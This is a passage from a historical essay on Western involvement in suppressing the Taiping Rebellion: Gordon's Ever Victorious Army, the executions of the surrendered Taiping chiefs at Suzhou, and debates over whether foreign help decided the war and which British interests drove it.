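Neither Ward nor the Chinese and American governments took his new Chinese nationality very seriously. Xue had promised the court that Ward would adopt Chinese dress and shave his forehead, but Ward refused, saying that Westerners would laugh at him. Prince Gong wrote that Ward was "still a foreigner" and that his heart was hard to fathom. After Ward died, the American secretary of state, William Seward, mourned him as "our distinguished citizen".

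Orbach's argument fits 1860 very well, when local officials were hiding what they did from Beijing and the British were officially neutral. It explains less about the fighting near Shanghai in the spring of 1862, when British and French regulars were openly attacking the Taiping, so Ward could not help hide their involvement. By then, deniability mattered to Britain mainly beyond the thirty-mile radius around Shanghai.

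### Burgevine and Holland

Burgevine took over after Ward's death, with the support of the foreign diplomats. In his one action in command, in November, he heavily defeated a Taiping force moving on Qingpu. But he drank, treated Yang and Wu rudely and refused repeated requests to take the army to Nanjing. He said that it lacked equipment and that the men would not go without their overdue pay. In early January 1863 by Orbach's dating, or the previous December by Gordon's, he struck Yang in a quarrel over that pay and seized money for the troops. Li Hongzhang, now governor of Jiangsu, dismissed Burgevine and temporarily removed Wu and Yang from their posts.

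Li then wanted a regular British officer, because he could hold the British authorities responsible for such a man's loyalty. In 1860, by contrast, Qing officials had preferred adventurers because no government backed them. Senior British officers had been scheming to get one of their own appointed, and Bruce, who had at first pleaded for Burgevine, came to agree. He wrote in March that the army under adventurers would be "as dangerous to us as the insurgents themselves".

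Li asked General Staveley to name a commander, and Staveley chose Gordon. Gordon was unwilling to push aside Captain Holland, a Royal Marine whom Hope had lent to Burgevine as chief of staff. Holland commanded while Gordon waited for Bruce to decide whether a British officer should hold the post. On 14 February 1863 Holland attacked Taicang, northwest of Shanghai, and breached the wall near a gate. The assault failed, and the Taiping rushed out over the breach and captured two of his 32-pounder guns. They later used both against Changshu, where one burst. Instructions from London settled the question of British command, and Gordon took over at the end of March.

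Burgevine had meanwhile gone to Beijing to complain. Gordon writes that the British and American ministers thought Li had treated Burgevine badly, and that Burgevine came back in May with an imperial edict restoring him to the command. Li was only a provincial governor, but he refused to carry out the edict, which the ministers had helped obtain. General Brown, Staveley's successor, refused to intervene, and Gordon kept the command.

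### Gordon's campaign

By the end of April 1863, Gordon had between 3,000 and 4,000 men in five infantry regiments and one of artillery. Most of the infantry carried Tower muskets. *Gordon's Campaign in China* lists 39 guns and howitzers, 14 mortars and three rocket tubes, a lot of artillery for so small a force. Boats carried the guns, the supplies and a portable bridge. Forty to fifty Chinese gunboats could move 2,000 infantry at a time, and one to three small paddle-steamers, commanded by Americans, worked with them. Each steamer had a 32-pounder in the bow and a howitzer in the stern, and needed only three or four feet of water. The shallow draught mattered because canals and creeks ran through all the countryside between Shanghai and Suzhou.

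Gordon first relieved Changshu, whose Taiping garrison had gone over to the Qing. He was preparing to attack Kunshan when Li redirected him to Taicang. The Taiping commander there had offered to surrender, let in some of the troops under Li's brother, and then killed or captured them. On 2 May Gordon's men stormed Taicang on their third attempt, but they took so much plunder that he had to bring them back to Songjiang before he could use them again.

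This costly assault convinced Gordon to attack the enemy's communications where he could. At Kunshan, the only road and canal to Suzhou ran close together between lakes. On 31 May the steamer *Hyson* and 350 infantry broke through the stockades guarding this route, and the *Hyson* drove the fleeing defenders almost to Suzhou, firing on them as they crowded onto narrow bridges. By Gordon's figures, about 8,000 of the Kunshan garrison surrendered. More than 4,000 Taiping drowned or were killed by the steamer's fire or by local villagers. Gordon made Kunshan his headquarters. In July he captured Wujiang, south of Suzhou, and took 4,000 prisoners. He enlisted several hundred of the men captured at Kunshan and Wujiang to replace soldiers who had deserted with their loot.

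In August Burgevine changed sides and joined the Taiping at Suzhou with about 120 foreigners and a small steamer, the *Kajow*, and Gordon became more cautious. But the foreigners and the Taiping did not get on. In early October Burgevine came out under a flag of truce and offered to bring his men over. Gordon agreed, but Burgevine changed his mind and attacked a Qing position on 12 October. A spark set off gunpowder aboard the *Kajow* and sank her, a captured powder boat also exploded, and he lost nearly half his foreigners that day. Gordon then staged a mock attack to help the survivors escape, and most of them reached his lines. The Taiping let Burgevine leave the next day. The British sent him to Japan, but he returned to China in 1864 and died in suspicious circumstances after the Qing arrested him.

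Gordon could now go back to surrounding Suzhou. By 19 November he and Li's troops had closed almost every route out of the city. A night attack on the stockades outside the east gate failed on 27 November. Two days later, his heavy guns breached the defences and his men captured them, but 27 officers were killed or wounded.

### The killings at Suzhou

The fullest account of what followed is a memorandum that Gordon wrote within a week. Augustus Lindley, an Englishman who had fought for the Taiping, reprinted it to condemn Gordon in *Ti-Ping Tien-Kwoh* (1866), which he published under the pen name Lin-Le. Lindley's commentary is hostile throughout, but the memorandum gives Gordon's own version.

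After the failed night attack, Li's general Cheng Xueqi told Gordon that several Taiping leaders in Suzhou wanted to surrender. The most important was Gao Yongkuan, one of many commanders whom Hong Xiuquan had made kings. Gao and his allies controlled four of the city's six gates. Tan Shaoguang, the king in command at Suzhou, was determined to fight. Gordon welcomed the offer because he expected heavy losses in an assault. On 1 December he told Cheng that Li should offer these leaders terms good enough to win them over.

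That evening Gordon met Gao in Cheng's boat. Gao had proposed that his men stay neutral during an attack. Gordon replied that he could not stop his own troops from looting a city they had stormed, so the chiefs should hand over a gate, fight or leave. He also said that he wanted to make the two sides "good friends", and that fear of foreign governments now kept the Qing from their former cruelties. The memorandum records no explicit promise to spare the chiefs' lives, but Gao could reasonably take these remarks as an assurance because they came from the British officer commanding the siege guns.

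Gordon asked for only Tan's life to be spared, and Cheng agreed that Tan, if captured, would be Gordon's prisoner. On 4 December Tan gave a dinner for the other chiefs, after which they prayed, put on their robes and crowns and began to argue. One of them stabbed Tan in the neck, and the others cut off his head and sent it to Cheng. That night the garrison shaved their heads, the sign of submission to the Qing, and the next day Cheng's men took over the east gate.

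Gordon then lost control of his army. He asked Li for two months' extra pay for his men, who had received no reward since he took command, and threatened to leave Li's service when Li refused. Li eventually offered one month. Gordon got the men to accept it, but only after some had tried to march on Li. He then sent the force back to Kunshan at Li's request. Cheng assured Gordon that Li had written to Beijing that he had shown the rebels mercy.

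Gordon stayed behind to meet his steamers. On the morning of 6 December, he went into the city and asked Gao whether everything was in order. Gao said it was, and soon afterwards rode out with the other chiefs to submit to Li at noon. From the east gate, Gordon saw a crowd near Cheng's stockades and assumed that the ceremony was taking place. Shortly after half past twelve, Qing soldiers ran cheering into the city and fired into the air. Cheng arrived looking pale and claimed that Gao had never gone to Li and must have run away. He also said that Gao had demanded command of 2,000 men and half of Suzhou, walled off from the rest, and that Li had refused. Gordon believed him about the demands.

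That evening Gordon found Gao's palace stripped. Gao's uncle begged him to stay at his house, where Gordon kept looters out until the early hours. When he went for help, Qing soldiers detained him for an hour, and his bodyguard reached the house too late to save it. In the morning Gao's son took him across the water to the place where Li's men had killed the chiefs. Gordon recognised four of the heads, including Gao's, which he took away at the son's request. He meant to use the steamers to frighten Li into releasing any surviving prisoners, but Li had gone into the city, so Gordon left him a note and returned to Kunshan. His later notes date the killings to 7 December, but the order of events in the memorandum suggests 6 December, which is probably right.

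Lin-Le suspected that Gordon had known of the plan in advance, but produced no good evidence. Gordon's account is fairly credible because it embarrasses him. He admits that he believed Cheng even though he knew another part of Cheng's story was false. Li's reasons are harder to establish. The trick at Taicang had given him reason to fear a surrender that left armed men inside a city, but the report of Gao's supposed demands comes from Cheng, who had lied to Gordon in the same conversation. One of Cheng's officers said that Li had ordered Cheng to carry out the executions.

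The Qing forces probably killed many others besides the chiefs. A journalist who visited Suzhou two weeks later described an execution ground soaked with blood, and his Chinese informants told him that 30,000 rebels had died there. That number is unreliable because it was hearsay and his paper opposed the British intervention, but the state of the ground suggests that many people died.

### What Gordon and Britain did

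On 16 December the foreign consuls at Shanghai condemned Li's "extreme treachery" in a resolution proposed by the acting British consul. They warned that the Qing could lose the sympathy of Western nations and the help of the foreign officers because of it. Gordon kept the army idle at Kunshan for more than two months but did not resign.

On 6 February 1864 Gordon wrote to Bruce that he would fight again and gave his reasons. Lin-Le prints the letter in order to attack it. Li had agreed to issue a proclamation clearing Gordon of any part in the executions. Gordon claimed to know that Burgevine planned to rejoin the Taiping, that more than 300 Europeans were ready to join them, and that Li would accept no other British officer in his place. He thought the war would end within six months if he fought, but might last six years if he left and the British government gave the Qing no support. He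 called his own army "a dangerous body" that he had a duty to dissolve quietly. He also asked Bruce to drop the matter of Li for the sake of relations with Beijing.

Gordon may well have believed all this, but he also had personal reasons for returning. Lin-Le points to Gordon's pay of 1,200 taels a month, about £400. Britain was also partly responsible for the argument about Burgevine, because the British had become afraid to leave a foreign-trained army near Shanghai without a British commander.

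The British government responded with inquiries and protests. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Layard told the Commons on 8 February that there had been "an act of great treachery" and that General Brown had stayed at Shanghai to investigate. In another answer recorded in Hansard, he said that the British minister in Beijing had made representations to the Qing government. When a member asked whether Gordon was still serving Li, Layard replied that Gordon served the Chinese government, not its governor. He understood that Gordon had stayed because disbanding the troops might endanger Shanghai.

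Colonel Sykes, an MP who had long opposed the intervention, made a larger charge on 4 March, according to Hansard. He said that Brown had sent 400 British and Indian troops to Taicang and 200 to Kunshan, both outside the thirty-mile radius, which freed Gordon's own men to attack Suzhou. If so, British regulars had helped to take Suzhou without fighting there, in breach of the government's stated policy. Sykes also told the House that the court had rewarded Li with the yellow jacket, one of its highest honours. Palmerston answered that he regretted none of the aims of British policy and still wanted the Qing to win. He described one order that had let British subjects enter Qing service and another for the Lay-Osborn flotilla, a steam fleet whose commander had already quarrelled with the Qing and left. Gordon had been back in the field since 23 February.

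### The last campaign and the disbandment

Gordon cut the remaining Taiping territory in two by taking Yixing and Liyang, west of Lake Tai. Both towns surrendered by early March, and he enlisted more than a thousand of the Liyang garrison. The defenders of Jintan then beat off three assaults and wounded Gordon in the leg. On 31 March one of his officers led about 2,000 men up to a Taiping camp near Jiangyin, hoping to take it before the artillery arrived. The officer took so long to prepare that the Taiping moved men onto both his flanks. His withdrawal became a rout, and he lost about 450 men. Gordon destroyed that Taiping force in April, failed in his first assault on Changzhou later that month, and took the city in May with Li's troops.

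By 1 June 1864, seven weeks before Nanjing fell, the army had been paid off and disbanded. Gordon had written in February that Li did not want it to go to Nanjing, since Zeng Guofan wanted to take the city himself. After Changzhou fell, the army had little left to do, and both Li and Gordon had reasons to be rid of it. Li had always disliked letting foreigners train Chinese troops, because he thought this weakened their discipline and perhaps their loyalty. Gordon considered his own men dangerous. Lin-Le writes that pressure from Parliament after Suzhou also forced the British government to revoke its orders allowing British officers to serve the Qing.

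In fourteen months under Gordon, the army cost about £200,000. Of its 130 foreign officers, 35 died and 73 were wounded. Of its Chinese soldiers, who numbered about 4,000, 520 died and 920 were wounded.

### The Ever-Triumphant Army in Zhejiang

France supported a similar force in the neighbouring province of Zhejiang, the Ever-Triumphant Army, made up of Qing recruits under French officers. According to Orbach, its leader was Prosper Giquel, a Frenchman who admired Chinese culture. Like Ward's force, it formed half-official ties with merchants, provincial officials and the court. Ward had spent two years getting his own side to accept him, but France backed Giquel from the start, and Ward had already shown Qing officials that such a force was possible.

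Giquel's army resisted attempts to merge it with Ward's, though the two sometimes fought together, and Ward was fatally wounded while helping Giquel's army. Zuo Zongtang, the governor of Zhejiang, first tried to restrict the army but became its patron in the autumn of 1863. It also failed at times. Gordon notes that the Taiping at Hangzhou, the provincial capital, repulsed one of its assaults before they abandoned the city in March 1864.

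The Qing made little effort to turn these forces into a national army. Smith (1978) found that drill, weapons and even the language of instruction differed from one force to another, with almost no coordination from Beijing. He suspects that the Manchus deliberately compartmentalized Western military knowledge so that nobody could use it against them.

### Who paid, who gave orders and who could dismiss the commander

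Chinese money paid for Ward's force and its successors throughout, though Britain let them buy old weapons and, according to British critics, lent Gordon some of his heavy guns. As the army became more official, control passed from Shanghai merchants to Li, the provincial governor. Li could choose Gordon's targets and refuse to take Burgevine back, but after January 1863 he relied on the British to supply a commander, and Gordon could threaten to leave.

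| Stage | Who paid | Who gave orders | Who could dismiss the commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Arms Corps, 1860 | Shanghai merchants, through Yang Fang | Wu Xu and Yang chose the towns; Ward led the attacks | Wu, who disbanded the corps |
| Foreign Legion, 1861 | Yang and his associates | Wu and Yang; Ward and Burgevine in the field | Wu and Yang, though the British navy broke up the force against their wishes |
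| Ever Victorious Army under Ward, 1862 | Shanghai merchants, through Wu and Yang, often late | Ward, as a Qing officer, jointly with Hope near Shanghai | The governor of Jiangsu and the court |
| Under Burgevine, 1862–63 | The same merchants, with pay overdue | Qing officials, whose requests to go to Nanjing Burgevine refused | Li Hongzhang, who dismissed him and ignored an edict to take him back |
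| Under Holland and Gordon, 1863–64 | Li's provincial government | Li set the main targets; Holland and then Gordon ran the operations | Li could end a commander's service; Britain could withdraw its officer |

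## Did foreign help decide the war?

Britain and France saved the Qing dynasty only if the Taiping would otherwise have beaten it; if Zeng Guofan's armies were going to win anyway, foreign help just hastened their victory. Western writers once commonly treated that help as decisive. Gregory wrote in 1969 that few still did, but Platt has since argued that foreigners largely determined the result. The question is hard to settle partly because the help took several forms, and the most visible one, the fighting around Shanghai, was probably not the most valuable.

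### Foreign troops and Chinese armies

Foreign regulars made up a tiny share of the soldiers fighting the Taiping. Most of the figures for the foreign side come from Gregory. The figures for the two Chinese provincial armies are the rough, less certain ones that histories of the war usually give.

| Force | Approximate strength |
|---|---|
| British regulars at Shanghai, January 1862 | 600–700 |
| British and Indian regulars at Shanghai, mid-1862 | 2,500 |
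| All foreign troops and volunteers at Shanghai, mid-1862 | 4,000 |
| British regulars at Shanghai, mid-1863 | 1,500 |
| Ever Victorious Army, 1862–64 | 3,000–7,000 |
| Anhui Army, 1864 | 60,000 |
| Hunan Army, at its height | over 100,000 |

The regulars could beat much larger forces because they had better guns and could move by water. The London Gazette describes an operation in spring 1862 in which gunboats carried 1,951 men and 12 guns to attack a strongly entrenched town near Shanghai. It also describes an attack on a camp of about 9,000 Taiping. But the allies had too few men to hold what they took, and they didn't plan to. Before the main clearing campaign, Hope, Staveley and the French admiral Protet signed an agreement, also printed there, to leave a garrison of 500 French infantry, 600 British and Indian infantry and half a battery of artillery at Shanghai afterwards. Qing troops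 had to hold the captured towns, and soon lost them. Apart from the defence of Shanghai in August 1860, British regulars fought the Taiping only in 1862.

By the end of the war, the Anhui Army had about fifteen times as many men as Gordon's force. But Gordon's heavy guns and steamers let his force do more than its size suggests. It sped up the reconquest of the country between Shanghai and Nanjing, but it never fought at Nanjing.

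Orbach rates the importance of Ward's battles even lower, as small to medium, because Ward fought mostly in a narrow strip near Shanghai and Ningbo and the Taiping retook many of the places he captured. He considers the formal British intervention that followed far more important, especially on the Shanghai front. This is fair if "intervention" covers everything Britain did there, including defending the city and giving Gordon a safe base, because the spring campaign by British regulars achieved no more lasting gains than Ward did.

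### Steamers and muskets

In early 1862 the Qing had soldiers at Anqing and money at Shanghai, and the Taiping capital lay on the river between them. Gentry (landowners and holders of examination degrees) from Suzhou had set up a joint defence bureau in Shanghai and asked Zeng for an army. According to *Kiangsu Local Finance and Li Hung-chang* (Usui, 1985), Zeng promised to send Li Hongzhang.

That spring, the Chinese authorities chartered British merchant steamers to bring Li and his troops down the Yangzi, straight through Taiping territory. Estimates of the number of men usually range from about 6,500 to 9,000. Hope let the shipowners accept the work as long as everyone treated it as "entirely exceptional". The consul, Medhurst, asked Bruce to approve it but conceded that it amounted to "a violation of the Neutrality Ordinance", which barred British subjects from aiding either side. When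 other shipowners later offered to carry Qing troops at Ningbo, the British appear to have discouraged them.

Transporting Li's troops was probably the most useful thing foreigners did for the dynasty relative to the effort it took. It needed no British soldiers, and the Qing side paid for it. It put the core of a second provincial army on the far side of Taiping territory, in the one part of Jiangsu where that army could find money, arms and a secure port. Li might have fought his way there overland, but he would have arrived much later and with fewer men.

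Arms sales are harder to measure. Britain mostly sold weapons that its own army was discarding, such as smooth-bore muskets and old field guns, and kept back the new Enfield rifles and Armstrong guns. In November 1862 Staveley reported that the Ever Victorious Army had recently received 10,000 muskets or similar weapons, more than it had soldiers, along with 12 twelve-pounder guns and a million rounds of ammunition. He also planned to sell the Qing the equipment of two regiments that were leaving for India. Ward and his relatives also bought arms for Li Hongzhang, and Orbach credits Ward with supplying thousands of rifles and several cannon. But Ward's brother could not get permission to export arms from the United States during the American Civil War, and much of what he bought, including gunboats, never reached China.

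Britain also tried to stop arms from reaching the Taiping. Deserters told the British in 1862 that about a tenth of the Taiping soldiers had muskets or rifles, and later reports described these weapons as poor. At Bruce's request, the authorities in Hong Kong and Singapore acted to stop traders from obtaining arms there for the rebels. From January 1863, any foreign ship trading anywhere on the Yangzi except Zhenjiang, Jiujiang and Hankou risked confiscation along with its cargo. Smuggling had been heavy before these measures, and it is unclear how much the measures reduced it.

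### Shanghai's revenue

When Suzhou fell in 1860, the Qing lost the military supplies stored there and most of the land tax from the surrounding countryside, which was among the most heavily taxed in the empire. Usui explains that Shanghai's defenders then had to fund themselves with customs duties on foreign trade, likin (a tax on goods), and contributions from merchants.

In a memorial of 1862, Li Hongzhang put the customs revenue at a little over 2,000,000 taels a year, which he reckoned as more than 200,000 a month. Britain and France, which were protecting this revenue, each took a fifth of it as an indemnity, together some 80,000 taels a month. That left Li just over 100,000 a month. Gordon's army cost about £200,000 over fourteen months, or roughly 43,000 taels a month at three taels to the pound. The customs money left after the indemnities could therefore have paid for two armies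 like Gordon's, even without likin or contributions.

Li could not freely spend this money when he arrived. Wu Xu, who had paid for Ward's force, ran the customs, and Li's investigation found that Wu had opened a bank and bought ships for his own profit. Li removed him after Burgevine's assault on Yang Fang and gave the important financial posts to men he trusted. Foreign protection kept the revenue in Qing territory, but Li himself had to manoeuvre for control of it before he could use it to pay soldiers.

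Gregory thinks Britain contributed most to the Taiping's defeat by keeping them from taking Shanghai and its "rich revenues". He also concedes that without this help the Qing would at least have had to fight longer. If the Qing had lost Shanghai, they would have lost the silver that paid Li's troops, and it might have gone to the Taiping instead.

Ningbo also offered the Taiping customs revenue, though less than Shanghai. A contemporary critic cited by Uhalley claimed that Ningbo under the Taiping could divert most of Shanghai's customs revenue. This seems exaggerated, because Ningbo was a much smaller port and its trade slumped while the Taiping held it.

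### The case that Zeng was already winning

The best argument against a decisive foreign role is the fall of Anqing in September 1861. The city guarded the Yangzi above Nanjing and anchored the Taiping position in Anhui, a province that had given the Taiping much of their strength. The Hunan Army besieged it for fifteen months. Taiping armies marched west to save it but failed after several large battles.

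No foreign troops helped Zeng at Anqing, and by his own account ships under foreign flags were supplying the Taiping garrison. His success there came before Britain's intervention and helped cause it by pushing the Taiping back towards the treaty ports. Gregory concludes that poor Taiping leadership and the slow pressure of Zeng's armies did far more to defeat the movement than Western forces.

Britain may have helped indirectly at Anqing. In March 1861 Chen Yucheng, one of the Taiping commanders trying to draw the besiegers away, stopped about fifty miles short of Hankou. Harry Parkes visited him there and advised him not to attack a port where British merchants were settling. Taking Hankou and neighbouring Wuchang might have forced Zeng to give up the siege. But Chen was already hesitating when Parkes arrived, so it is hard to say how much the advice mattered.

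The siege of Nanjing also supports Gregory's argument. The Hunan Army began the siege in May 1862 without foreign troops. That autumn Li Xiucheng returned with a large army but failed to break it, even though Burgevine had refused to bring the Ever Victorious Army to help the besiegers.

Zeng denied that he needed foreign soldiers. When reports spread in mid-1862 that Britain might bring more troops from India, he told the court that China already had the means to recover Jiangsu and Zhejiang. Zuo Zongtang added that the recent defeats near Shanghai showed that the barbarians were as afraid of the rebels as the Qing troops were. Both men had reasons to play down foreign help, since they wanted credit for the victory and feared what the foreigners would ask for afterwards. Still, commanders who expected to lose would have been unlikely to oppose reinforcements in the middle of a war.

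Gregory studied British policy, and he says that properly judging whether foreign help decided the war would require a closer look at the Chinese campaigns and at the state of the Taiping in their last years.

### The case that foreign help tipped the balance

Platt writes that the two sides in the long stalemate were "so intractably balanced" that British and other foreign interventions determined the outcome "to a large degree". He describes these interventions as often half-hearted and in many ways effective "purely by accident". On this account, even a small, unplanned intervention could change the outcome because the sides were so evenly matched, so the fact that Britain sent only a few thousand men does not refute his argument.

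The argument that foreign help decided the war assumes that the two sides were evenly matched when the help arrived. That describes 1860 reasonably well, when the Taiping had just destroyed the main Qing siege army and taken Suzhou, but it fits 1862 less well, because the Taiping had lost Anhui by then.

Uhalley also concludes that foreign intervention made "a great deal of difference" to the outcome. His study of Ningbo shows convincingly that foreign ships could take a city the Qing could not take alone. But one port held for five months is weak evidence about who would have won the war.

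Historians in the People's Republic of China have stressed foreign hostility to the Taiping. Luo Ergang wrote that England began "big scale military action" against the Taiping state in the spring of 1862, and that troops from India had reinforced the British and French forces in China. Gregory disputes the scale of this action. British land forces in China stayed at around 5,000 men through the last years of the war. Staveley asked for Indian troops because he thought they stood the Shanghai climate better, but the War Office reprimanded him and told him he could safely reduce his force. The British effort was smaller than Luo claimed, though it could still have had a large effect on the war.

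The Japanese statesman Ito Hirobumi went furthest, saying in 1909 that the intervention had "arrested a normal and healthy process of nature" and that the dynasty's fall would be all the more violent for the delay. He was right that it would soon fall, as it did in 1912. But that is weak evidence about the 1860s, since a dynasty can be strong enough to survive one rebellion and still collapse fifty years later.

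### What if the Taiping had taken Shanghai?

The Taiping had their best chance to take Shanghai in August 1860, when Li Xiucheng's men drove back the last Qing outposts and reached the city walls. Fire from the European garrison, which included Royal Marines and Indian troops, then stopped them, according to *British involvement with the Taiping rebellion 1860*. If the foreigners had stayed in their own settlements, Li would almost certainly have taken the Chinese city. The siege of Anqing was then only two months old, and the emperor fled Beijing within weeks. Money and steamships from Shanghai might have let the Taiping relieve Anqing by river.

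The Taiping would have needed foreign co-operation to get either customs revenue or a fleet. Foreign merchants paid the customs duties, so the revenue would have lasted only if they kept trading and their governments let them pay the Taiping. Buying a fleet was also difficult. The Qing paid for the Lay-Osborn flotilla but never used it, because its commander would not take orders from provincial officials. The Taiping bought arms from smugglers and hired foreign adventurers, so they could probably have obtained a few armed steamers, but it is doubtful that a few would have been enough to control the Yangzi.

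If the Taiping had captured Shanghai in early 1862, Li Hongzhang would have had no port to land at and no customs revenue, and the Taiping would probably have kept Suzhou for much longer. Li Xiucheng could then have attacked the besiegers of Nanjing without an enemy army growing behind him. Zeng might have had to lift the siege, but Anqing had already fallen, and he would still have held the river above Nanjing and the inland provinces that supported his army.

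Foreign help is therefore most likely to have been decisive in 1860, when the allies turned Li Xiucheng away from Shanghai even as they weakened the Qing by invading the north. By 1862 the Qing would more likely than not have won without foreign help, though it would have taken longer. Gregory points out that a longer war could have ended with the foreign powers dividing up China.

Army accounts could narrow the disagreement. If much of Shanghai's silver went to the troops besieging Nanjing, the defence of Shanghai mattered to the main front as well as to Li Hongzhang's. Records of where the Taiping stationed their men in 1862 and 1863 would show how many of them the foreign-backed forces kept away from Nanjing. The date when Nanjing began to starve also matters. If food ran short only after Suzhou fell in December 1863, the eastern campaign probably helped bring Nanjing down, but if the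 city was already starving by then, Zeng's blockade was working without that campaign.

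## What interests were the Western powers protecting?

The evidence is strongest that Britain was protecting the trade it hoped to have with China and its treaty rights to that trade. There is also good evidence that growing British interests in Shanghai drew British forces into the fighting there. The evidence for the other proposed motives is much weaker. The American Civil War may have made ministers more willing to approve the fighting, and the Qing indemnities gave them a stake in the customs revenue, but there is little evidence connecting either to the decision to fight. What British officials wrote about opium and about rivalry with Russia and France is mostly evidence against those motives. Religion was the least important motive in British policy, though it mattered more to the French.

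### Present trade and expected trade

Foreign trade held up well during the rebellion. Bruce wrote in October 1861 that it was "rather a matter of surprise that trade should continue at all". He reported exports of 85,000 bales of silk between June 1860 and June 1861, the year after the Taiping took Suzhou. Gregory puts Shanghai's exports in 1858 at about 73,000 bales. In July 1862, when British troops had been fighting the Taiping for months, Staveley wrote from Shanghai that Europeans trading in Taiping country met with civility and that "trade seems in a thriving state".

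The trade values that Gregory takes from a parliamentary return are more mixed.

| | 1860 | 1862 | 1864 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British exports to China, excluding opium | £5.3 million | £3.1 million | £4.7 million |
| British imports from China | £9.3 million | £12.1 million | £14.2 million |

Exports fell by about two-fifths in two years, but Gregory thinks this probably had more to do with speculation after the new treaty than with the rebellion. Richard Cobden, the free-trade MP, described the same pattern in the Commons in 1864. According to Hansard's *Affairs of China Resolution*, he said Britain had fought three wars in twenty years to open China, and that after each one merchants had sent speculative cargoes in the hope of a bigger market.

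China's silk exports to Britain fell sharply only later, from £3.0 million in 1862 to under £0.5 million in 1864, after the fighting around Suzhou had destroyed the mulberry trees. Gregory sees this decline as more a result of the intervention than a cause of it.

Gregory concludes that Britain was protecting future sales, since the rebellion had done little damage to existing trade by 1862. Officials cared less about tea, silk and opium, the main business of the established merchant houses, than about a future market for British manufactures. They believed the rebellion was ruining that market by impoverishing China. In April 1862 Bruce warned Russell that British trade faced "practical annihilation". He feared that a Taiping victory would leave China "a mass of agriculturists governed by a theocracy", with no place for commerce or industry. He dismissed Hong Rengan's plans for railways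 and banks as a trick to win over the missionaries.

Palmerston gave similar reasons in Parliament. Hansard records that on 20 May 1864 an MP named Baxter asked the government to stop helping the Qing. Palmerston replied that Britain had interfered in China "because our treaty rights were endangered and our national interests were at stake", and spoke of the advantages of "uninterrupted commerce with one-third of the human race". Eleven days later he told the House that the merchants in China were only the outlets through which "the thousand rills of upland industry" reached the world's markets.

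Many merchants opposed helping the Qing, including Baxter, who had goods in the treaty ports. Jardine, Matheson & Co., the leading British firm on the China coast, advised in September 1862 that it would be better to come to terms with the Taiping than to suppress them. In his 1957 doctoral thesis, *British Attitudes and Policy Towards the Taiping Rebellion in China 1850-64*, Gregory found no evidence that merchants, still less missionaries, had decisively influenced official policy.

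T. R. Banister, a historian of China's foreign trade, thought the rebellion could have held back growth that the trade figures don't show, and called its total effect on trade "incalculable". Gregory answers that no great boom followed when the war ended, which suggests that British officials had overestimated the market. But they could still have acted on their belief in the market, even if it was wrong.

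Several of the clearest statements of these interests call for caution because they date from after Hope's attack of February 1862, when Bruce and Palmerston had a policy to defend. Bruce's notice of 26 May 1860 is stronger evidence because he issued it before any British soldier had fought the Taiping. According to *British involvement with the Taiping rebellion 1860*, Bruce wrote that Shanghai was open to foreign trade and that commerce would suffer a severe blow if the war reached the city.

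British officials also spoke of the suffering the Taiping caused, and Platt accepts that many who justified intervention on humanitarian grounds were sincere. In June 1862, after the people of Zhoushan, an island near Ningbo, drove off a Taiping attack, Russell wrote that Britain ought to help the Chinese resist "these scourges". Palmerston told the Commons in his speech of 20 May that people in one ravaged district had resorted to eating human flesh. He then linked this suffering to trade, asking whether such a state of things was "conducive to British commerce". Concern for civilians may have made the intervention easier to support, but Palmerston still wanted a Qing victory after the killings at Suzhou.

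### Shanghai and the wider China trade

British manufacturers had sold disappointingly little to China. Chappell (2016), in *The limits of the Shanghai bridgehead*, cites parliamentary returns showing that China took £1.75 million of Britain's £77.8 million in manufactured exports in 1853, or about 2.2 per cent. In 1862 it took £2.02 million out of £123.8 million, or about 1.6 per cent. Gregory gives a higher figure for 1862, £3.1 million, because he uses a return compiled on a different basis, but even that would have been only about 2.5 per cent of the total.

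The Spectator warned in June 1864 that English figures on the China trade were misleading without those for India and Singapore. British subjects sold China large amounts of Indian goods, above all opium, so China mattered more to the British Empire as a whole than these percentages suggest. But the percentages do measure the trade that Palmerston said he was defending, the sale of British manufactures.

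Shanghai was growing much faster than the wider trade with China. It had fewer than 300 foreign residents in the early 1850s, and Chappell finds that British shipping to the port more than trebled between 1852 and 1861. He calls Shanghai a "bridgehead", a term historians of empire use for a local foothold of traders, residents and officials who can draw on the power of the home country. On his account, British interests there had become large enough to draw in British forces when the Taiping attacked the port in 1860 and 1862. The wider trade was too weak to justify the cost and possible consequences of a larger war, so the intervention remained small and brought Britain no new territory.

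Chappell's argument explains the geography of the fighting better than a general hope of future trade does. Britain defended Shanghai for years but never sent its own troops to besiege Nanjing, which a government that wanted to open the whole Chinese market might have considered more important. The two explanations are also compatible, since ministers could hope for a great market in China and still refuse to spend much on it while British sales there remained poor.

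Ningbo fits this explanation less well, because it was a minor port and Dew stormed it anyway. Not everyone with money in Shanghai wanted the Taiping gone. Refugees from the war had pushed up rents in the foreign settlement, and in March 1864 Bruce suggested privately to Russell that land speculators did not want the Taiping driven out of the province, because the refugees would then return to Suzhou and rents would fall. Weak trade was probably not the only limit on the intervention. The policy was also unpopular in Britain, where the Peace Societies organised about ten memorials to the Foreign Office in late 1862, and critics often warned that Britain might end up governing China as it governed India.

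### The American war and cotton

Platt argues that the American Civil War helped push Britain to intervene in China's civil war. By the late 1850s, according to *Empire of Cotton*, the United States supplied 77 per cent of the 800 million pounds of cotton that Britain consumed. The United States was also Britain's largest export market. In April 1861 Lincoln ordered a blockade of the Confederate ports, which threatened British mills with a cotton shortage. Earl Grey, a former cabinet minister, described the United States and China as Britain's two most important markets, and Platt reasons that Britain now risked losing both at once. Britain intervened in China, although it could instead have intervened in America to reopen the cotton trade.

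Platt thinks Britain treated the two wars differently because of judgments about ancestry and culture more than because of any difference in international law. He quotes the *Examiner*, a London weekly, which wrote in July 1862 that Britain should have stayed out if the Chinese had been "of the same race as ourselves".

Platt connects the two wars by citing a boast by Palmerston in May 1864 that the intervention in China had let Britain come through the American war unscathed. Platt is probably referring to the speech of 20 May. According to Hansard, Palmerston said only that the great expansion of trade with China had, "among other things", helped Britain to bear its losses from the American war without disaster. He did not say that Britain had intervened in China because of those losses.

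The timing is also evidence against a strong version of the argument. Bruce decided to defend Shanghai almost a year before Lincoln's blockade. Hope made the important decisions of the winter of 1861–62 in China, and the second Taiping advance on Shanghai is enough to explain them without cotton.

China was also too small a customer to replace the American market, since British exports to China were lower in 1862 than in 1860. Imports from China support Platt's argument better. By Gregory's figures, Britain's imports from China other than silk rose by about £4.6 million between 1862 and 1864. Some of this may have been raw cotton, which British mills were then buying wherever they could. But this growth came after Britain had joined the war, so it is better evidence that Britain benefited from joining than of why it joined.

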